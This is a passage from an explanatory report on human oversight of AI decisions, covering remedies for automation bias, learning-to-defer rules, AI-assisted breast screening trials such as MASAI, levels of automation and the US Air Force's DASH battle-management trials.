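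The costs of forcing count against using it in the strait, even though more than half the flags there are wrong. If forcing led the analyst to reject 19% more of the 90 wrong flags, the coastguard would avoid about 17 inspections and save about 340. If it also led the analyst to reject 5% more of the 80 correct flags, the coastguard would miss four more smugglers, at a net cost of about 320. A 30-second pause on each of the 170 flags would also take 85 minutes.

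On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, participants who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A manager who picked the display with the best user ratings could easily end up with the one that led people to accept the most mistakes.

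The benefit may not carry over to professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

Asking analysts to judge a track before they see the classifier's answer is also awkward on a watch floor, because the flag is usually why they open the track. To hide the answer, the coastguard would have to mix in unflagged tracks, and adding an equal number would double the analysts' work.

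### Practice with feedback

People can also learn how a particular machine's confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was their only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. The table shows how often they judged the AI correctly.

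| The AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, but had much more difficulty with one whose confidence was reversed. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these slow learners had come to ignore the AI's confidence instead of reversing it.

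Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple formula. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's estimate that it is right, then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both according to how surprising the result was. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from about 0.6 to −1.9 and *w* rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. When that AI reported 60% confidence, a typical participant would have thought it about 70% likely to be right at first, but only about 32% likely by the end.

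A trust rating mixes *b* and *w* together, but participants had to change both to handle the overconfident AI.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have told its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time, far more often than with most classifiers. Participants also got instant feedback, whereas the analyst on the strait may wait hours for a boarding party's report or never get one.

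The coastguard could make up for the delay by replaying old cases. For each of 50 past flags, an analyst could see the score, guess what inspectors found and then read the report. Since 47% of the flags were right, the mix of right and wrong flags would be close to the one in the experiment, where 50 trials took about nine minutes. To teach the analyst about missed smugglers as well, the coastguard would have to add cases from its random boardings. Analysts would also have to practise again after engineers retrained the classifier, because a score of 0.7 might no longer mean the same thing.

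### Warnings about automation bias

As one safeguard, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this a vague recognition of human fallibility. A provider might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning, whether or not it improved anyone's decisions.

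Being aware of biases may not be enough to prevent them. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which tested 44 physicians, the group given error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9%, and the group given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. Training in AI clearly didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because both groups had it.

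A general warning can also do harm if it makes people distrust good advice along with bad. If it led the strait's analyst to ignore one flag in five at random, then for every 1,000 vessels the coastguard would save 680 by avoiding 34 inspections but lose 1,600 by missing 16 more smugglers. A more useful warning would name a situation in which the classifier's flags are less reliable, such as heavy rain on the radar.

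### Comparing the remedies

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures below give only a rough idea of which remedies work better.

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing confidence | Useful if the scores are accurate and change the decision | Almost none | Mixed |
| Explaining outputs | From no clear gain to about 7 points over a bare answer, partly because of better advice | Reading time for each case | Many trials with conflicting results |
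| Disclosing limits | Unknown; small changes in trust ratings | A few minutes, once | One large experiment without decisions |
| Features from the MAST checklist | 2 points among officers, possibly chance | 2 seconds per pair of faces | Fair for officers, weak for analysts |
| Judgement first, forced pause or advice on demand | 19 points when the AI was wrong, about 1 point overall | Up to 30 seconds per case | One good experiment, and a failure in psychiatry |
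| Practice with feedback | 24 to 32 points at judging whether the AI was right | About nine minutes, once | One clear experiment on an artificial task |
| General warnings | Unknown | Almost none | Weak |

Practice has the largest effect for the time it takes, though its figures aren't directly comparable with the rest because participants had no answer of their own to use instead. It is also easy to try with old boarding records. The MAST features and some of the medical explanations raised trust without a clear gain in accuracy, and general warnings could just as easily lower trust in all answers, right or wrong.

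The coastguard should therefore start with practice on past flags, and show the analyst a score and evidence that takes seconds to check. It could keep forced judgements for the types of vessel on which the classifier is often wrong, since a pause on every flag would add more than an hour per 1,000 vessels. When testing each change, it should count rejected wrong flags and rejected correct flags separately. If the analyst still can't tell wrong flags from correct ones, the coastguard can consider rules that remove some of the analyst's choices.

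## Should the machine decide which cases a person sees?

One such rule lets the classifier identify some vessels on its own and passes the rest to the analyst. The rule therefore determines which tracks the analyst sees and which of the classifier's answers go unchecked. The analyst in the strait already works under a crude version, normally opening only the flagged tracks. The best evidence on more careful versions comes from medicine, particularly breast screening.

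### When to pass a case on

In *selective prediction*, a program answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the case to someone else. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and unanswered cases in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for an unanswered case, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*, which is 90% when *c* is 0.1.

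A fixed penalty for passing on a case does not depend on who receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore proposed *learning to defer*, in which the rule also depends on how well that person does on similar cases. Its hypothetical example is a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Selective prediction would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer.

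In general, the system should pass a case on when

E[L(person) | x] + c < E[L(machine) | x]

Here *x* is the information the machine has on the case, L is the loss from the machine's or the person's decision, and *c* is now the cost of the person's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved the simplest version, in which all errors are equally bad and *c* is zero. The system should then give the person any case where the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. The person may know things that are not in *x*, such as what the harbour master said on the phone. Engineers don't need that information, only a record of how often people were right about cases that looked like this one.

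In the strait example, suppose an officer can send up a drone for 10 and see for certain whether a vessel carries contraband. If *p* is the chance that it does, passing the vessel to the officer costs 10 + 20*p*, because a boat is then sent only to real smugglers. Without the officer, the best choice is the cheaper of letting the vessel go (100*p*) and inspecting it (20). Passing it on is therefore worthwhile when *p* is between 12.5% and 50%. Doing so saves 6 for a vessel at 20%, but only 0.6 for an average flagged vessel, at 47%. This is the same value-of-information calculation as before, with the officer's look as the data.

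Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. If officers are good at judging trawlers, engineers should train a simple classifier to do well on yachts and leave the trawlers to the officers. A simple classifier trained to do well on all vessels may be mediocre on both types.

### A thousand cases

Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are easy and 300 are hard. The machine is right on 99% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the person on 95% and 85%.

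| Who decides | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 693 | 210 | 903 |
| Person decides all | 665 | 255 | 920 |
| Machine decides easy, person decides hard | 693 | 255 | 948 |
| Person decides easy, machine decides hard | 665 | 210 | 875 |

Correct routing gets 28 more cases right than the person alone, and the person reviews 300 cases instead of 1,000. Reversed routing does worse than either the person or the machine alone. Sending the person 300 cases at random would get about 908 right, so nearly all the gain comes from telling hard cases from easy ones.

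The system doesn't have to sort cases perfectly. Each hard case it passes to the person adds 0.15 correct answers on average. If it keeps all the easy cases, it needs to recognise only 38% of the hard ones to beat the person alone.

### A deferral system for medical scans

Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision makers, because data on real ones were hard to get. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, used the recorded opinions of real clinicians. Their system, CoDoC, works with a diagnostic program that the hospital can't modify, so it uses only the program's confidence score. For each past case, engineers collect the program's score, the clinician's conclusion and the true diagnosis. They estimate whether the program or clinicians did better at each score, smoothing the estimates because cancers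 are too rare for raw counts to be reliable. CoDoC then passes a scan to a clinician if clinicians did better at its score.

The main test used scans of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two people normally read each scan there, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human readings per woman |
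|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The arrangement in the third row improves on double reading with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the rounded figures imply about 20%. They also call the one-reader version superior to double reading, but it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers.

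In Dhaka, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of them but added nothing for the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test answers, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Even then it barely improved on the programs, so no rule based on the programs' scores alone would have been much use. A hospital could run the same check on its old cases before it buys a deferral system.

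All these results come from simulations. The clinicians had already given their opinions during ordinary work, without a machine choosing their cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) said the research used a "hypothetical medical setting".

### A trial with 106,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested routing in a working screening programme. Software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists also saw the score, and that the software marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

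*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

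| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI support is acceptably safe by that standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers. England launched a larger trial in November 2026, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast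 cancer screening trial* (2026).

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected in that time otherwise. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable reading, though only longer follow-up can confirm it.

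MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the scores and marks, which may account for many of the extra cancers detected. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for most women, but not dropping both readers.

In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, software labelled low-risk breast scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The abstract on cancer.fr reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the radiologists also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, an increase that failed the trial's test of acceptability. The trial compared both procedures on the same women (a paired design), so radiologists working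 the standard way could still find a cancer in a scan that the software had cleared. A clinic that used only the new procedure would lose that protection.

### Highlighting part of a picture

A system can also direct a person's attention within a single scene. Around 2000, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues ran experiments in which people searched a simulated landscape for military targets while a head-mounted display highlighted some of them. Highlighting sped up the search for those targets, but people tended to miss unmarked ones.

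Later work found much the same. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that useful cues narrowed people's attention and impaired their search for uncued targets, with similar results in virtual reality. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 people look for one object among 48 in a room, using cues that were sometimes wrong. Searches with the cues were fast and accurate, but people sometimes relied on the cues too much.

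Highlighting can still be worthwhile. Suppose an analyst finds 60% of the smugglers in a camera picture unaided. With highlights, the analyst finds 95% of the highlighted smugglers but only 30% of the others. If the software highlights 80% of smugglers, the analyst finds 82% of them. If smugglers change their boats and the software highlights only 40%, the analyst finds 56%, fewer than without highlights. The analyst would have no obvious sign of the change, because the highlighted vessels would look as convincing as before.

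MASAI included two precautions against this. Radiologists read each scan before turning on the software's marks, and the software offered marks on only about 30% of scans. The trial did not test either precaution separately.

### How routing fails

Deferral depends on the machine having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and on unfamiliar data it may not. Suppose 100 of the 700 easy-looking cases are of a new kind. The machine is as confident about them as ever but gets only half right, while the person would get 85% right. Routing now gets 899 cases right, and the person alone would get 910.

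Dvijotham and colleagues tested a milder change by running a diagnostic program on scans from an American population it had not trained on, and the program became less accurate. After they refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local scans, including 139 cancers, the program and radiologists together did better than either alone. This remedy works only if someone notices that the population has changed and has local cases with known diagnoses.

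Sending a person only hard cases may also tire them or make them lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. In the 1,000-case example, if the person's accuracy on hard cases fell from 85% to below 76%, it would be better to let the person decide every case.

Readers of the cleared or low-risk cases have the opposite problem, because they rarely see a cancer. Earlier studies of MASAI's software found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among the top-scoring tenth of scans. At the trial's detection rate, that means roughly one cancer in 18 scans on the double-reading list, but one in 1,200 on the single-reading list. A radiologist who read 5,000 scans a year from the single-reading list would find about four cancers.

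Skill may fade as a result, and MASAI was not designed to detect this. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they still read the ordinary mix without AI in about half their sessions. Those sessions disappear once a screening programme adopts the system for everyone. The trial also kept radiologists with two years' experience or less off the single-reading list, and newcomers need a way to gain that experience.

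Mistakes are hardest to notice in cases that are never passed to a person. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of old scans, the software gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of interval cancers. Judging it only on cancers that radiologists had already found made it look much safer than it was for the cancers they had missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer Norwegian simulation that cut human reading by about 70% and missed only 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The same caution applies to that figure because it leaves out interval cancers.

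An unchecked system also stops producing the data its rule depends on. If people never see the easy cases, nobody can tell whether people have become better than the machine at judging those cases, just as a coastguard that boards only flagged vessels can't count the smugglers it misses.

### Reviewing what the machine cleared

The most direct remedy is to send people a random sample of the cases the machine cleared. If they establish the true answer for *n* of these cases and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the machine's error rate on cleared cases is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For example, 300 checks without a mistake suggest a rate below 1%.

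Large changes show up sooner. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar cases, the machine would be wrong on 56 of the 700 cases it kept, or 8%. A random sample of 50 of those 700 would contain four mistakes on average, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. Even with those 50 added, the person would read 350 cases instead of 1,000. Rare targets require many more checks. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared scans contains a missed cancer would take about 3,000 checks that find none.

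The reviewer shouldn't know which cases the machine has cleared, because someone who expects to find nothing may not look carefully. Mixing the sample of cleared cases into the ordinary list hides which ones they are, and also gives the reviewer some practice on easy cases.

The reviewer's answer shouldn't automatically replace the machine's, though. On the original easy cases, the machine is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 95%. If their errors are independent, the machine is right in about 84% of their disagreements. Someone has to settle those disagreements with better evidence, such as a biopsy or a boarding.

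Cases that people have cleared need review too, and a machine can help choose which ones. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, software scored mammograms that radiologists had cleared. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, women with scores in the top 6.9% could join, and the researchers randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone, according to Gudmundsson (2026) in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Hall (2026) reported in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had MRI.

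The software in that trial chose where to collect better data, which is decisions-to-data with the machine making the selection. But its choice can't replace a random sample, because both the radiologists and the software would miss a cancer with a low score.

On the strait, the system should also show a person any vessels unlike those in its training data, whatever their scores. If the coastguard doesn't have time to review a random sample as well, it can't tell when the classifier is no longer safe to use unsupervised.

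## Which steps of the loop should be automated, and does speed help?

A deferral rule determines which vessels the classifier handles alone. The coastguard must also decide how much of the work on each vessel to automate. The software could stop at a label such as "probable smuggler", or it could go on to choose a response and launch a boat.

### Four stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) tried to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model has four stages, which roughly match Boyd's four steps, and each can be automated a little or a lot.

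| Stage | Boyd's step | A little automation on the strait | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Observe | The analyst points the camera and software keeps it steady | Software decides where the camera points |
| Analysing information | Orient | Software joins radar echoes into tracks | The classifier labels a vessel "probable smuggler" |
| Choosing an action | Decide | Software lists possible responses | Software picks a response, and the analyst has a minute to veto it |
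| Carrying it out | Act | Software plots a course for the boat | Software launches a drone and flies it to the vessel |

The second row is the loosest match because analysis in the four-stage model covers only the handling of incoming data, a small part of Boyd's orientation. The amount of automation can also differ from stage to stage. For example, a machine may make the diagnosis on its own and a doctor choose the treatment, or the other way around.

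### When the automation breaks down

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them from the 1990s and 2000s, looked at how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. A later stage or a higher level within a stage counted as more automation. The table shows how closely each outcome followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Correlation with the degree of automation |
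|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 (possibly chance) |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked, but hurt when it stopped and people had to take over. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A plausible reason is that people keep the situation in mind when they have to work out what to do from an analysis, and can skip that work when they only have to approve a choice.

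The benefit in routine work is well established, but the harm is less certain. Only about half of the experiments included a breakdown, and the statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an effect in the predicted direction. Under two-sided tests, the results for breakdowns and for awareness would both miss the usual 5% cut-off. The breakdowns were also complete, so people knew they had to take over, whereas nothing alerts them when a classifier starts to miss yachts.

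Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in reasonably complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather build design principles from observation. Their view is a good reason not to treat the line between analysis and choice as a universal rule.

The trade-off itself is simple arithmetic. Suppose automatic dispatch saves the coastguard G per vessel while it works and costs it H per vessel when it fails. If it fails for a share *f* of vessels, it is worth having when

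*f* < G ÷ (G + H)

With a saving of 2 and a loss of 30, the limit is about 6%. Smugglers who learn what triggers a dispatch can raise *f*, and they will do so on the nights that matter most to them.

The stage doesn't determine how large H is. Turning a camera automatically is an action, but a mistake wastes only a few seconds. A mistake in analysis, such as leaving a vessel unflagged, can let a smuggler through without anybody finding out. In the experiments with highlighted targets, the software only directed people's attention, and they still missed targets it hadn't marked. Before automating a step, the coastguard should therefore ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether somebody would notice it in time to undo it.

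### Putting the machine into Boyd's diagram

Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, redrew Boyd's loop for an official who works with a trained model. They split orientation between the model, which receives only the input data, and the person's judgement, which can also draw on a direct look at the world. Both feed the decision, and the results of the action may go back into the training data.

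Preece and colleagues then sort cases by who is equipped to deal with them:

- *Known knowns* are cases within the bounds of the training data.
- *Known unknowns* are new cases of a kind that the system's makers expect it to handle.
- *Unknown knowns* lie outside the model's scope but within the person's knowledge.
- *Unknown unknowns* lie outside both.

A person adds most in the third group, which includes the ferry that the harbour master diverted. An officer who joins only at the end and sees only a recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so they can't catch mistakes even if they have the formal power to decide. This is the best argument for keeping people involved in observing and orienting even where the software does both well, but it holds only if they look at more than the tracks the classifier has already scored.

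For simplicity, Preece and colleagues left out Boyd's arrows of implicit guidance, including the one that shows people's beliefs affecting where they look next. Their diagram therefore shows how a person and a model can share a decision, but not how either guides the search for data.

Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, gives the machine its own loop, which interacts with the human's. The machine can orient using a model of its human partner, which helps it predict when that person is likely to make an error or need help. Blaha wants teammates to get inside each other's loops to prevent confusion, whereas Boyd wanted to get inside an adversary's loop to cause it. On the strait, such a program might detect that the analyst had not opened a northern track for three hours and display one.

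Blaha offers this as a way of thinking about teams and makes no claim about how to build one. If the program's model of the analyst is wrong, it would bring up the wrong tracks.

### Objections to the loop

According to Blaha, many writers on military command consider the loop too simple because it names four steps without specifying the mental work in each one or how long it takes. In 2004 Rousseau and Breton broke each step into modules that engineers could program. They also renamed the steps data gathering, situation understanding, action selection and action implementation, which are close to the stages of Parasuraman and colleagues.

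Brehmer's 2005 version of the loop adds delays, which greatly affect the value of speed. If a boat needs an hour to reach a trawler and report what is on board, software that makes a new plan every eight seconds will produce 450 plans before the first report arrives. None of those plans can use the report, and a badly designed program might keep sending boats because the trawler is still on the radar.

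Bryant argued in 2006 that adding parts to Boyd's loop was not enough, and proposed a different loop, Critique-Explore-Compare-Adapt. People using it hold an explicit model of how they think the situation works, ask what information they need, gather it, and compare it with the model. For example, an analyst would start from the belief that smugglers use the southern channel and look for observations that could count against it. This is close to decisions-to-data, and the analysts in the 1989 route experiment failed to do it.

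The feedback paths in Boyd's full diagram address part of this criticism. But the diagram has no times on its arrows and no step in which people deliberately look for contrary evidence. Blaha also cites reviews that found the rival models more alike than different.

The other complaint is about the popular emphasis on speed. Blaha notes that people can think only so fast, and concludes that the loop's real strength is in predicting the other side's decisions. The Pentagon's work on command software puts more emphasis on speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* summarizes the reasoning, which is that a side completing the cycle faster can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers". The US Air Force has since tried to measure how much faster software can make its staff.

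### The Air Force trials of 2025

In 2025 the Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks and covered one function from an Air Force model that breaks command into more than 50 decisions. Companies and the Air Force's own programmers wrote the software, much of it during the trials, and air battle managers tried it in simulated combat.

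| | DASH-1, April | DASH-2, July | DASH-3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible | Match a weapon to a target | Write a full course of action |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with AI | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions with AI | 10 plans, against 3 for people | More plans than people made |
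| Quality | Machine errors on a par with human errors | Machine errors on a par with human errors | Best machine 97% viable, people 48% |

In DASH-1, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it, so they had practice as well as software the second time. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, but we can't tell from the trial how much it contributed. Giving half the crews the AI first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI.

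The DASH-2 figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes come from Major General Robert Claude, who spoke to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that not all of the machine's plans were completely viable. One kind of mistake was picking a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected a person to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

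Other officials gave different numbers. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold speedup, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). An airman told the same reporter that the task took about 10 minutes without AI. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people did, but 10 plans is just over three times as many as 3. The officials may have measured different things, such as the time until the software answered and the time until a person chose, but they haven't published enough detail to tell.

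One company's tool made valid recommendations about 70% of the time. Ohlund projected that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Even if software has an error rate "on par" with people's, it will make more errors if it produces more plans. At a 30% error rate, about 90 of 300 plans would be invalid, compared with about one of three.

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British staff planned air strikes, moved aircraft from a damaged base and protected a drifting navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that 48% of people's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best machine. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

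### How much the 97% shows

The comparison sets the best of seven development teams against typical human performance. Henley gives no viability figure for the other six tools or for the best human crew. Choosing the best tool after scoring also tends to inflate its result through luck. If all seven tools were truly 90% viable and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97% on average. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it would matter to anyone choosing between the tools.

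The human planners also had several disadvantages, which Ohlund described in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Before the trial they read about 20 pages of background, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

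The software received the same background, but the winning company's developers had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. Part of the 97% is therefore due to this human preparation. A fairer test would give the human planners a well-organised reference tool too. They might still lose, since software can search spreadsheets far faster than anyone can read them, but the gap would probably shrink.

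Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains how the evaluators judged viability, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Neither reports how good the final plans were after people had worked with the machine's suggestions, which is the result that matters most for teaming. If the best tool is right 97% of the time, a person who edits its plans can raise that rate by at most three percentage points and could easily lower it. The large analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often make the results worse when the machine is the stronger partner.

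Henley also reports that trust in the software rose steadily during DASH-3. This is based on what participants said, chiefly Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical but came to see the tools as a good starting point and described some outputs as "about 80% solutions". Henley mentions no test of whether people trusted the better tools more than the weaker ones, or whether they caught the invalid plans. The organisers could have tested this by planting a few plans with known faults and counting how many the crews approved.

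### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions into one chain at an event called MASH. Each function used software from a different company, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The first program recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the third added the supporting forces the plan would need. At least the last two functions involve choice rather than analysis, and the older experiments found that breakdowns did the most harm at the choice stage.

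Chaining programs also makes errors in the final result more likely. If three programs are each right 90% of the time, the chain is right 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming their errors are independent and no program corrects an earlier one's mistakes. At 97% each, the chain is right 91% of the time. A person who checked the first program's output and corrected every mistake would raise the 73% to 81%. An early check also saves people from examining detailed plans that rest on a wrong first step.

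Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six. During that week the crew also gained practice, and the developers had time to change the software at the crew's request. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes operators giving feedback to programmers who sat directly behind them. This is a sensible way to build software, but people who helped shape a tool are poor judges of how well others will use it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing, though early trends resembled those of 2025.

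Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that human-machine teams can free an operator's attention, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund plans to give later crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test judgement better than matching weapons to targets does, but evaluators would find it harder to tell which plans were right.

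### Who checks 6,000 plans?

Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a solution, checking 6,000 takes

6,000 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

Fifty people could keep up with the software, but needing that many would defeat the purpose, so the software ranked its own recommendations. If people look only at the top three for each problem, they check 60 solutions in 30 minutes. They never see the other 99%, so they are trusting the ranking whether or not they trust any particular plan.

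The value of making so many plans depends almost entirely on that ranking. Suppose the quality of plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people can pick out the best of the three they see. With about 300 plans for each problem and a perfect ranking, the best plan they see scores nearly 100. If the ranking is no better than chance, the best of the three scores 75 on average, the same as if someone had written just three plans of the same mixed quality by hand.

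Looking at three plans protects people against scattered mistakes. If 30% of plans are invalid at random, all three will be invalid for only 2.7% of problems. But a ranking that ignores cloud will tend to put several infrared weapons near the top, and then all three fail together. Three different kinds of plan, such as an infrared weapon, a radar-guided one and a jammer, are a better safeguard than the three highest-scoring plans.

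One way to test the ranking is to add a plan drawn at random from the rest, without marking it. This takes ten more minutes for 20 problems. If the ranking were worthless, the random plan would be the best of the four about a quarter of the time, or in five of the 20 problems. If it hardly ever is, the ranking has some value.

Checking a plan may also take longer than thirty seconds. A plan for a bomber can involve refuelling, electronic warfare and several routes. At five minutes each, the 60 top-ranked plans would take five hours to check. The most useful suggestions may take longest, because they draw on things the person wouldn't have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft where a satellite might have done the job at less risk. But he also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services'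 systems, and so would struggle to spot a bad plan that used them.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made all the recommendations and ranked them. By the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop. Both labels concern who gives the final approval. In a system that makes 6,000 plans an hour, the choice of which 60 to show people may affect the outcome more than who approves the final plan.

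### Deciding under time pressure

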